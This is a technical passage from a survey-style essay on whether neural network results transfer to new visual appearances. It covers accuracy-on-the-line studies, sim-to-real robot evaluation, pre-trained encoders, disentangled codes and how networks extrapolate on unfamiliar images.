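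Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, attribute the linear trend to the models being similar. The trend follows if a weaker model is rarely right about an image that a stronger one gets wrong, and if this stays roughly true on the new images. They also doubt that the probit scale has any special meaning. For 66 ImageNet models, a line with one bend fitted the untransformed accuracies almost exactly as well as a straight line fitted the accuracies on the probit scale. The good probit fit is therefore weak evidence for the model of skill and difficulty.

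Miller and colleagues studied a case that they could solve mathematically. Two classes of points form round clouds in a space with d dimensions, and a flat boundary separates them. The new environment multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. They prove that, with high probability,

probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(held-out accuracy),

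with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The random movement hardly matters because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to have little to do with the features a classifier uses.

The proof depends on that randomness. The linear relationship can break down if the environment changes in the direction of something the classifier relies on. New appearances are not random in this sense. For example, replacing white walls with hedges changes features that a maze network is likely to use.

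### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues themselves report several failures, the clearest of which involves a change of appearance. In Camelyon17, the network must decide whether a microscope image of tissue contains a tumour, and the new images come from a different hospital, which stains and photographs its samples differently. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The R² between the two accuracies was 0.40. Averaging each model over ten training runs gave 0.39, so random variation between runs did not cause the weak correlation.

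Training on images with colours randomly altered to imitate the differences between hospitals raised average accuracy at the new hospital and increased R² to 0.77. Averaging over ten runs then raised R² to 0.95. The models trained this way all had fairly high held-out accuracy, so nobody knows whether weaker models would have fit the same line. Still, the result suggests that the correlation is much stronger when training already covers the kind of change the test introduces.

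The statistical form of a change also matters. R² was 0.44 when Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, but 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. Both kinds of noise make an image look speckled or blotchy, and it is not obvious from looking at them that one would preserve the ranking of models so much better.

The correlation also failed in an early version of the wildlife dataset, which divided photographs from the same cameras at random into training and held-out sets. The cameras often take several pictures in quick succession, so many held-out photographs were nearly identical to training photographs. Pre-trained models all scored well on the held-out set, but their scores on new cameras varied widely. A later version separated the photographs by date, and its held-out scores correlated much more strongly with scores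 on new cameras. Tests of agents probably have a similar problem when they always begin from almost the same position as in training.

Pre-training on other data can also move a model off the line. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured how far a model's accuracy on new images exceeds what the line predicts from its held-out accuracy. Networks pre-trained on large, varied datasets rose above the line midway through further training on the target dataset. By the end of that training, they had returned to the line on re-creations of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they kept part of their advantage on two collections that differ more from ImageNet.

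Training on the target data thus made the networks more accurate on both old and new images, but it removed an advantage they had on the new ones. This also makes held-out scores a poor basis for comparing a network trained from scratch with one trained on a much wider range of data.

### Checking the line without labels

Checking whether the line holds normally requires the correct answers for the new images. Baek and colleagues found a way to check without them. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, and plotted this agreement on new images against agreement on held-out images. Agreement followed almost the same line as accuracy where accuracy followed one, and followed no line where accuracy didn't, as in Camelyon17. On datasets where the pattern held, the method estimated accuracy on new images to within about 2 percentage points on average.

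In principle, a researcher could run many maze networks on unlabelled garden images and look for the same pattern, but later tests were less encouraging. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of predicting performance on unlabelled images, including this one, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most did well on artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, which researchers had usually used to test them. They generally failed on natural changes such as new styles, backgrounds and camera positions.

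### When a better held-out score means a worse new score

A higher score on held-out data can come with a lower score elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a classifier trained mostly on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which might therefore mistake any animal on grass for a cow.

Suppose network A uses only the animal and is right 90% of the time on any background. Network B also uses the background. It is right 95% of the time when the background is usual for that animal, and 40% of the time when it is not.

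| Share of images with the usual background | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 98% (training and held-out images) | 90% | 93.9% |
| 95% | 90% | 92.3% |
| 50% | 90% | 67.5% |

B scores higher as long as more than about 91% of the images have the usual background, and below that the other network does. A researcher who chose between the networks by held-out score would therefore discard the one that works in more places. If they ran all further tests only on the network they kept, they would never find this out.

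Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced such reversals with real images. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the correct label, which was whether the digit was below five. They mislabelled some training images and trained networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The new test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with better held-out scores did better on these images when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were.

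Their second experiment used satellite images in which the region partly predicted the type of building or site. It involved more than 400 trained models:

| Training labels | Did the models fit every training label? | Relation between held-out and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Yes | Positive |
| Many wrong | Yes | Negative |
| Many wrong | No | Positive, but weaker |

Wrong labels caused the reversal only when the models memorised them. The misleading link between region and answer did not cause it without wrong labels.

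Sanyal and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. To fit a wrong label, the classifier has to give some weight to features irrelevant to the task. Each weight may be small and do little harm in the training environment, but a new environment can shift many of these features at once, and the small effects add up.

They prove a lower limit on the resulting error. Let k be the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the new environment pushes these features against the classifier's weights, σ how much the push varies, and C the largest score that the classifier gives to any point on the positive side. Under the conditions of the proof, a point that the classifier had placed on that side changes sides with probability at least

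1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

If τ, M and σ are 1, γ is 0.5 and C is 10, this probability is at least 71% with 40 irrelevant features and more than 99.9% with 100. More training data can make matters worse, because a larger set mislabelled at the same rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with label noise, larger training sets raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy in the new environment.

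It is unclear how often these conditions occur in work with agents. Wrong labels are less of a concern when a simulator calculates rewards exactly. They are more of a concern for robot policies that learn from human demonstrations, because people make mistakes and a large network can memorise those mistakes.

### Whether the tests include the changes that matter

The regularity has also seemed to show that shortcuts are a minor problem in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed to work across environments, using seven image datasets. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods. If shortcuts did much damage, methods that try to avoid them ought to have done better.

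Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the tests are at fault. They derive conditions that a new environment must meet to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* describes a version of the condition in which the shortcut's correlation with the label must reverse or become much weaker in the new environment. In the example with cows, a test in which 95% of backgrounds are the usual ones does not meet this condition, so the network that relies on grass still scores higher, and scores in the old and new environments remain correlated.

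When the conditions hold, the strong positive correlation should disappear. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that correlation in most of the leading benchmarks, and concluded that those benchmarks cannot show whether a method avoids shortcuts.

This is a strong objection to treating the correlation as evidence that shortcuts are harmless, but a weaker one to using it for prediction. If most of the changes that models meet in practice leave their shortcuts intact, held-out scores will usually rank the models correctly. Predicting how a model will do in a particular new environment requires knowing which cues that environment breaks. A purely visual change would expose a network that relied on the exact shade of the walls, but not the network that heads for the top right corner.

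Averages can also hide reversals within a single test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of images on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. They found such groups in widely used collections, some containing more than half of the images. The method looks for reversals, so a few small ones would not be surprising, but groups that large, whose images also share recognisable features, are harder to dismiss. The correlation on the remaining images must be positive enough to outweigh them.

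A correlation can also be high because many of the models have failed. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trained models to predict from census data whether people in different US states earned more than $50,000. When they converted the data into numerical summaries of text, many of the models predicted the same answer for everyone. Such a model's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right, so the failed models cluster tightly on the plot. That cluster can raise R² even if none of the models has learned anything that transfers. Agents that stand still in every environment could have the same effect on a plot of game scores.

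As of these 2025 results, the correlation is common in standard image collections, but a strong correlation across a whole test set does not show that it holds for every kind of image in the set. Almost all of this evidence concerns classifiers. The closely matched agents that Stone and colleagues tested diverged in performance when the colours changed, as one would expect if the correlation, where it exists, cannot rank close competitors.

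### Simulators and real robots

Robotics researchers have tested whether scores in one environment predict scores in another, because trials on real robots are slow and expensive. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a real laboratory to build a virtual copy of it, then ran nine navigation networks in both. With the simulator's standard settings, the correlation between the two sets of success rates was only 0.18.

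Most of the mismatch came from the simulator's physics. Simulated robots slid along walls when they hit them, and the networks had learned to use this to take short cuts that a real robot could not. Kadian and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.844 by adjusting the simulator's settings. With only nine networks, though, that figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.97. It is also higher than it would be for a new robot or building, because the settings were tuned to improve the match.

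*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, which tests policies trained on data from real robots in simulated copies of real scenes. The researchers adjusted the simulated arm until it moved like the real one, and placed photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects to reduce the visual difference. They found a strong correlation between simulated and real success. This is good evidence that a carefully matched simulator can rank policies, but weak evidence that findings carry over to environments that look different, because the researchers worked to remove differences in appearance.

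More recent simulators use a video model, which generates the images that a robot's cameras would record after each movement. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind adapted such a model to respond to a robot's actions. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The simulator predicted how the versions would rank, both in familiar scenes and in scenes with new backgrounds, new objects or added clutter.

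That last result involves real changes of appearance, but the predictions for altered scenes came from simulating those scenes. A researcher who can generate the garden can test the policy there instead of assuming that its score on plain mazes will carry over.

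## The case that it depends on how the network represents images

On the third view, whether a finding carries over depends on how the network represents images. If the network represents a garden image much as it represents the plain image of the same state, its score on plain mazes is a good guide to its score in the garden, and a poor guide otherwise. A researcher who has some images of the garden can examine how the network represents them even without being able to simulate the garden.

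### Splitting the network in two

The list of numbers that the encoder passes to the policy is also called a code. Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, which introduces a method for training agents that transfer, describe the network as one function applied after another:

action = π(F(image)),

where F is the encoder and π is the policy. Suppose F gives the plain and garden images of every state the same code. The policy then receives the same input under both drawings and acts in the same way, so the network earns the same score in both.

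In that case, the codes for garden images would have a non-negligible probability in training, even though the images themselves would still have near-zero probability. On the third view, this answers the argument from missing training signal, because the policy needs practice on the codes it will receive, whatever images they come from.

If generalisation depends on how the network represents images, part of the problem is explaining why the encoder would represent a hedge like a wall. Training on plain mazes doesn't teach the encoder to do this, so something else has to, such as earlier training on other images.

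### How a change in the code spreads

In practice, the two codes will be similar at best. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, start from the policy's sensitivity L, which is the most that the action can change for each unit of change in the code. It follows directly that

change in action ≤ L × change in code.

Suppose a policy outputs how many centimetres a robot's hand should move, and L is 2. If a new tablecloth changes the code by 0.05, the movement changes by at most 0.1 cm. If it changes the code by 3, the limit is 6 cm, which guarantees very little. The movement might still be correct, because the policy may ignore the numbers that changed.

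A maze network chooses between separate moves, usually by scoring each one and taking the highest. If a change in the maze's appearance shifts every score by at most 0.1, the network still chooses the same move wherever the best move led by more than 0.2. Where two moves are nearly tied for best, a tiny change in how the network represents the image can change which one it chooses.

This limit covers a single decision, and errors can accumulate over an episode. Lyu and colleagues also bound the difference in total reward. When the rules and starting states stay the same, their bound is

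K × L × ρ × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^T),

where K is the reward's sensitivity to the action, ρ is the largest change in the code, γ is a discount on later rewards and T + 1 is the number of steps. The bound therefore grows with the length of the episode. It also compares the two appearances along the same sequence of states, whereas in a real episode a slightly wrong movement leads to a slightly different next state.

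The effect of those different states depends on the task. If each movement added an error of up to 0.1 cm, a hand could be 5 cm off course after 50 movements. If each movement also enlarged the existing error by 10%, the hand could be about 116 cm off. If the policy instead corrected 10% of the existing error each time, the hand would never be more than 1 cm off.

### Twelve cube colours

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) tested these ideas on a large scale, though with encoders much smaller than those now common in robotics. They used a robot finger with three joints in a bowl-shaped arena containing a cube. The finger had to reach the cube in one task and push it to a target position in the other.

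The researchers first trained 240 encoders on simulated images of the arena. Each encoder compressed an image into ten numbers, and a second network, the decoder, used those numbers to produce an approximation of the image. They then froze the encoders so that training a policy could not change them.

The cube could have 12 colours, as Dittadi (2023), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, explains. The encoders trained on eight of them and the policies on four of those eight:

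| Cube colours | Did the encoder train on them? | Did the policy train on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Four training colours | Yes | Yes |
| Four colours new to the policy | Yes | No |
| Four colours new to the encoder | No | No |

Träuble and colleagues trained 11,520 policies. For reaching, they trained 20 policies on each encoder. Pushing took about ten times as much computation, so they used only 96 of the encoders and trained ten policies on each. They repeated everything with a penalty on large weights in the policy's first layer. Besides the encoder's code, each policy received the finger's joint angles and speeds directly, so it depended on the image mainly for information about the cube.

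The policies that earned more reward with the training colours also tended to earn more with colours new to the policy. But their reward with the training colours did not correlate with their reward when the colours were new to the encoder. This held for both tasks.

The two tests look alike to a person because both change only the colour of a cube. Neither set of colours appeared in the policy's training. The within-environment finding helped to rank policies only when the encoder already represented the colour, as the third view predicts.

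The narrow range of training scores cannot be the whole explanation. Nearly all the reaching policies scored almost perfectly in training, and small differences between scores are often poor predictors, but these differences did predict reward with the colours new to the policy.

The result also partly supports the first view. The ranking carried over only to colours on which the encoders had trained, so generalisation was limited by the encoder's training data instead of the policy's. The codes became unreliable outside that data. Dittadi reports that encoders often encoded the cube's rotation incorrectly when its colour was unfamiliar, although the rotation itself was familiar.

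### Success beyond the encoder's training

A lack of correlation with training reward does not mean that the policies failed. Träuble and colleagues also tested 960 of the reaching policies in simulation after replacing the cube with a sphere, a shape that neither the encoders nor the policies had seen. They measured success by how much of the possible distance to the object the finger covered.

When the sphere had one of the training colours, every policy stopped within 5 cm of it on average, and mean success was 95%. For colours new to the policy, more than 98.5% of policies got that close. Even for colours new to the encoder, almost 70% did, and mean success was above 80%.

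These results favour the second view, at least for reaching. They also show how much the outcome depends on the task. The finger can reach an object without information about its rotation, so the policy can still succeed when the encoder gets the rotation wrong.

The researchers then ran 960 policies on the real robot with a red cube, a colour the policies had been trained on. They gave the policies no further training and had not used randomised rendering, which varies the simulator's appearance so that reality looks like one more variation. Many of the policies still covered most of the distance to the cube.

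Träuble and colleagues then selected 50 policies whose encoders had done well on a separate test with real images, and tried them with green and blue cubes. About 80% of these policies brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube, though the rate for unselected policies would probably have been lower. For pushing, they describe successful examples on the real robot but give no success rate.

Adding random noise to the encoders' training images improved results on the real robot. The noise trained the encoders to ignore some irrelevant changes, even without randomised rendering.

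### A cheap test of the encoder

The test that selected those 50 policies needs no policy at all. It has three steps:

1. Take the frozen encoder's codes for images with the policy's training colours.
2. Train a small network to predict the true state, such as the cube's position and rotation, from those codes.
3. Measure the small network's errors on images with a new appearance, leaving out the factor that changed.

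Learning to reach the cube took about 1,000 times as much computation as training the small network, so researchers can save computation by using the test as a proxy for running policies. Smaller errors give a higher score.

On the reaching task, with colours new to the encoder, the proxy score and the policies' reward had a rank correlation of 0.89 in one set of policies and 0.80 in the other; one set was trained with the penalty on large weights and the other without it. A rank correlation compares two orderings and equals 1 when they are identical. When a small network of the same kind was given only familiar colours, its accuracy had correlations of −0.11 and −0.17 with that reward. An encoder that describes familiar images well can therefore still produce misleading codes when the colour changes.

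Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, applied a similar idea to nine pre-trained encoders. They measured how accurately a simple network could use each encoder's output to recover the state of a simulated scene, including the positions, shapes and materials of objects and the robot's pose. They then trained robot policies on the same encoders. The correlation between this accuracy and the policies' success averaged 0.75 across four sets of tasks, ranging from 0.69 to 0.87. The average correlation with success was −0.04 for the encoders' ability to separate objects from their background, a proxy that earlier researchers had proposed.

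Dong and colleagues also found a strong correlation, across five of the encoders, between accuracy in simulation and success on a real arm. The policies for the real arm learned from demonstrations on that arm, so the ranking of the encoders carried over from simulation, but no policy had to. Their test mostly resembles the familiar-colour version of the proxy, because it does not isolate a change of appearance between training and testing.

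The encoders ranked differently by policy success in each simulator. CLIP and DINOv2, which were pre-trained on very large collections of internet images, did relatively poorly in MetaWorld, whose graphics are cartoonish. DINOv2 was among the better encoders in the more realistic kitchens of RoboCasa. The simulators differ in their tasks as well as their appearance, but an encoder chosen for its results in MetaWorld would have been a poor choice for RoboCasa.

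### The dispute over disentangled codes

One long-standing proposal for a code that transfers well is a disentangled one, in which each number, or small group of numbers, changes with one factor of the scene, such as an object's colour, and stays the same when the others change.

Higgins and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that should pick up oranges and avoid apples. In training, the oranges are always in blue rooms and the apples in red ones. If the network represents "orange in a blue room" as one value and "apple in a red room" as another, the policy has no suitable response when the fruits swap rooms. If the network represents fruit and room separately, the policy can learn to use only the fruit.

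Their encoder, a β-VAE, learns from images without labels by maximising

log p(image | code) − β × D,

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and D measures how far the codes depart from a standard set of independent bell curves. A larger β makes the encoder use its numbers more economically, which tends to separate the factors.

Higgins and colleagues froze a disentangled encoder, trained policies on it, and tested them without further training. In a 3D game, they tested each policy with objects in a room of a different colour from the one where it had learned about them. For a simulated robot arm, the tests included new camera positions, new object colours and a real arm. They report a median improvement in transfer of 270% over standard agents. An entangled encoder trained on the same images generally transferred less well, so extra images alone did not explain the gain.

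They also varied β in the game and found a correlation of 0.6 between disentanglement and reward in the new room. The encoder had already been trained on every object in every room, so the combinations of objects and room in this test were new only to the policy.

Later results were mixed. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced more than a million photographs of real objects and matching simulated images. Encoders trained in simulation transferred poorly to the photographs, although simulation was useful for choosing training methods and settings. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020), by many of the researchers behind the robot finger study, tested 1,080 trained models and found that disentanglement was a good predictor of how well a second network could read the state from the code under a new appearance.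 According to Dittadi, disentanglement helped only with colours the encoder knew, and the benefit came mostly from codes that separated the factors almost perfectly.

Träuble and colleagues then looked for the same benefit in policies. On the reaching task, some measures of disentanglement correlated only weakly with reward when the colours were new to the policy. This correlation disappeared when they compared encoders whose codes were equally easy to read. They found no correlation when the colours were new to the encoder. The penalty on large weights, which should help a policy ignore irrelevant numbers, improved transfer in general but did not make disentangled codes more useful than others.

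A small example may help to reconcile these results. Suppose a scene has a position p and a colour c. A disentangled code would be (p, c), and an entangled code would be (p + c, p − c). A policy can recover the position from the entangled code by averaging the two numbers, and training on several colours would teach it to do this. But if c is always 0 in training, both numbers equal p, and a policy that uses only the first number will be wrong by c when the colour changes.

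Separating the factors should therefore help most when the policy's training has little variety. In the game used by Higgins and colleagues, the policy had trained with some objects in only one room, whereas the robot finger's policies had trained on four colours in random order. This difference would fit both results, though nobody has shown that it explains the disagreement. The third view remains possible either way, since it requires only that the policy can use the new codes, not that each number has a separate meaning.

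### Large pre-trained encoders

More recent studies also separate the encoder from the policy, but use encoders trained on millions of images. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) studies agents that learn a model of their environment. It compares an encoder trained from scratch with frozen, partly retrained and fully retrained versions of DINOv2 and CLIP.

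In one task, a simulated arm picked up objects from a table. Unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar positions reduced reward by only 4.7% on average. When the table also changed from light to dark wood, the agent trained from scratch did worse than one acting at random, and so did agents whose pre-trained encoders had been fully retrained. The reward of an agent with a partly retrained DINOv2 fell by 28%. In a driving task, bad weather and darkness reduced reward by 87% for the agent trained from scratch, compared with 33% for the agent with a frozen DINOv2.

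Jones and colleagues plotted the codes of familiar and altered images of the table. The two sets of codes overlapped for the encoders that transferred well and formed separate clusters for the encoder trained from scratch, as the third view predicts. But a flattened plot can distort distances, and the two sets can overlap even if images of the same state have different codes.

Reward in the original environment did not help predict which agents would cope with the largest change. Its correlation with reward after that change was −0.22 in driving and −0.50 at the table. Each correlation comes from only a handful of encoder versions, so a modest positive relationship remains possible. Still, more retraining generally raised scores at the original table, but full retraining ruined transfer to the dark one.

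Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, isolated the effect of appearance more strictly. They trained agents to find an object, such as a bed, in a simulated house, then tested them in the original house and an altered version, using the same held-out starting positions in both. The altered house had the same layout but different surfaces, lighting and sky, different-looking objects, and some added clutter. The table gives success rates for six of their eight types of agent. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the environment and plans with it. MAE, I-JEPA and DINOv2 are encoders pre-trained in different ways.

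| Learning method and encoder | Original appearance | New appearance |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained from scratch | 94% | 29% |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 92% | 25% |
| PPO, frozen I-JEPA | 90% | 37% |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 92% | 66% |
| TD-MPC2, trained from scratch | 99% | 51% |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 99% | 83% |

Under PPO, the agents with MAE and DINOv2 had the same held-out score but very different scores in the redecorated house. Doing well there therefore depended on which frozen, pre-trained encoder the agent used, not just on having one.

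The encoder was probably not the only influence. With the same frozen DINOv2, agents succeeded in the new house 66% of the time under one learning method and 83% under the other. Those agents also differed in how many weights they trained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the policy. Srivastava and colleagues measured success but did not compare the codes, so their results fit the third view without directly testing its mechanism.

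Training on a robot task can also damage a good encoder. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, 2025) reports that ordinary training on actions degrades the visual representations of vision-language-action models, and that a method that keeps them aligned improves out-of-distribution performance. Experiments in *MAPS* (2025) also suggest that training can do this damage, since freezing the vision encoder generally helped such models, although freezing alone did not reliably produce generalisation.

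Some findings about encoders do carry over. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) compares pre-trained encoders on robot tasks in familiar and altered conditions. In both, keeping separate features for different parts of the image consistently worked better than summarising the whole image, whether the encoder was ResNet-50 or DINOv2.

### Whether the view is circular

The third view can explain any result after the fact. If an agent succeeds in the garden, its codes must have been similar enough, and if it fails, they must have been too different. The view predicts results only if researchers measure the encoder before they test the policy.

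The proxy test does this because it involves no actions or rewards. It could have given high scores to encoders whose policies then failed, but this rarely happened across the 240 encoders. Choosing 50 policies for the green and blue cubes was also a prediction made in advance, but it was a weaker test because Träuble and colleagues did not try low-scoring policies on the same cubes.

The proxy measures whether a small network can still read the new codes, not how far they have moved. This is an advantage when the codes change harmlessly. Researchers with a simulator could also measure distance directly by drawing each state in both styles and comparing its two codes. Srivastava and colleagues propose this as the next step for their houses.

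The proxy test needs images with a new appearance and known states, which can be hard to collect in the real world. Images from another environment are sometimes enough. In the robot finger study, proxy scores on simulated cubes in unfamiliar colours also predicted success on the real robot. But a researcher who has only images of plain mazes cannot run the test.

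## What networks do with images unlike any in training

Without images of the new environment, a researcher must rely on general findings about how networks respond to unfamiliar images. Researchers have found three kinds of response. If the responses are arbitrary, scores on plain mazes will not help predict scores in the garden. If all networks give the same default answer, they will earn the same score in the garden, however they ranked before. If a network responds to each new image as it does to the most similar training image, its score will depend on which images it treats as similar.

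### Confident errors far from the data

The older expectation is that networks give wrong answers with great confidence. A classifier usually computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of answer k = e^(score k) / Σ e^(score j), summed over all answers j.

The highest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence approaches 100% as an input moves further and further away. Their proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. It runs as follows:

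1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every score is a linear function of the input.
2. Multiply every pixel value of an image by a factor α, and let α grow. Since the number of regions is finite and each is convex, the image eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In that region, each score changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the fastest-rising score pulls ahead of the others without limit.
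4. Softmax turns this growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100%.

For example, if one score equals 2α and the only other score equals α, the confidence is 73% when α is 1, 99.3% when it is 5 and 99.995% when it is 10. The proof doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, and it applies to almost every starting image, as long as no two scores change in exactly the same way within a region. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, only means that α must be larger to reach the same confidence.

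Real images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, but they still measured confidence on real images. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way and another on equal numbers of photographs and noise images. For the noise images, the target was equal probability for all ten classes.

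| Test images | Average confidence, standard training | Average confidence, noise images added |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

Only the CIFAR-10 images belong to the ten classes, so every answer on the other images is wrong. A completely uncertain network would have 10% confidence in each class.

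Both networks had a held-out error of 8.87%, but their confidence on noise differed by more than 70 percentage points, a difference that a held-out test could not have revealed. This supports the view that findings hold only in the training environment. The extra training had almost no effect on the network's responses to photographs of other objects, so correcting responses to one kind of unfamiliar image need not correct them for another.

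The standard network was less confident on every unfamiliar collection of images than on its own test photographs, which we would have no reason to expect if its responses were arbitrary.

A network's design also matters. Many current networks contain layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses a mathematical theory of neural networks to show that a single such layer stops outputs from growing without limit. In its experiments on small problems, the outputs of standard networks exploded outside the training range. Networks with the extra layer avoided this, though their outputs can still be wrong.

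### Falling back on the average answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks whose inputs contain many values, as images do. They found that as inputs become less familiar, the outputs often approach a constant. This constant is usually close to the optimal constant solution, which is the best single answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input:

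f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the correct answer for training example i and L is the penalty for answering f. The solution depends on the penalty. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it is the share of each label in the training data. For a network that predicts a number and pays a squared penalty, it is the average of the training answers. If the network also predicts its own uncertainty, the solution combines that average with the overall spread of the answers, so the network should report more uncertainty about unfamiliar images.

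Suppose a maze network learns to imitate a player whose moves are 40% right, 30% down, 20% left and 10% up. In a maze where the correct move is up, an image drawn in the familiar style has features that multiply the odds of "up" by e⁶, or about 400. In an unfamiliar style, the features have only a fraction s of their usual strength, so they multiply the odds by e^(6s).

| Strength of the features (s) | Up | Right | Down | Left |
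|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 32% | 24% | 16% |
| 0 | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

At half strength, the network is less confident but still correct. At a fifth, it gives moving right the highest probability, because that was the most common move in training. At zero, it gives the same probabilities for every maze.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues looked for this drift in networks trained on eight datasets:

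| Training data | Less familiar test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same kinds of photograph with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches, and renditions in other artistic styles |
| Product pictures | Photographs, clip art and artworks of the same kinds of item |
| Pictures of skin lesions | Pictures of patients from other countries |
| Faces, to predict age | Blurred faces |
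| Animals and other living things | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| Non-living objects | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

A simple linear classifier measured how unfamiliar a set of test images was by how well it could tell them from the training images. It was trained on features that a separate, pre-trained network extracted from both sets. The score is the average probability the classifier assigns to the correct source of the test images, from 0.5 for indistinguishable sets to 1 for perfectly separated ones.

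The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this score. If the training set had mazes of all sizes and the test set had only large ones, the classifier could recognise many images as coming from the test set, even though the network had trained on mazes just like them.

In general, the higher the score, the closer the network's outputs were to the optimal constant solution. The pattern held for images and text, different kinds of network, and three kinds of penalty. The evidence from reviews is weaker, because Kang, Setlur and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model misclassified. Model outputs are probably less confident for misclassified reviews, so this choice may have exaggerated the drift towards the constant solution. The sketches and clip art are more relevant to the garden maze, since they show familiar things in a new style.

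The networks that predicted their own uncertainty predicted more of it for unfamiliar images. That part of their output grew, so the outputs were not simply getting smaller.

### Why the features shrink

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a table of weights and then adds fixed numbers called biases. Kang, Setlur and colleagues explain the drift in three steps.

First, the weights in later layers respond mainly to a few directions, and the features of training images lie mostly along them. The features of unfamiliar images overlap less with those directions, so they produce a weaker signal. Second, the signal weakens further at each layer. If each of five layers passed on half the usual strength, about 3% would be left at the end. Third, the biases do not depend on the image, so they determine more of the output as the signal fades.

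The researchers checked each step on networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on rotated ones, and on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on noisy photographs. In the later layers, the signal weakened as the rotation or noise increased, and a smaller share of the features lay along the directions the weights responded to. When the researchers replaced the signal entering a late layer with zero, leaving only the biases, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution. The signal also weakened in a larger network trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches, and in networks with and without layer normalisation.

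*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) describes a similar effect. The features of unfamiliar images tended to gather near the origin, where every value is zero, rather than near the boundaries between classes.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues also prove that training a simplified kind of deep network pushes each layer towards weights that respond to only one direction, so features that miss this direction nearly vanish. The proof gives less support to the claim about biases, because the network's final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the two classes. That bias approximates the optimal constant solution if the labels of those examples occur in about the same proportions as in the whole training set.

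### Unfamiliar images that produce strong features

Outputs do not always drift towards the optimal constant solution as images become less familiar. When Kang, Setlur and colleagues used adversarial inputs, handwritten digits deliberately altered to make a network fail, the features became stronger and the outputs moved further from that solution.

Faces were another exception. Age predictions moved towards the default as blur increased, but when the researchers added random black and white specks, the predictions moved away from the default, to higher ages. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, though they did not test this.

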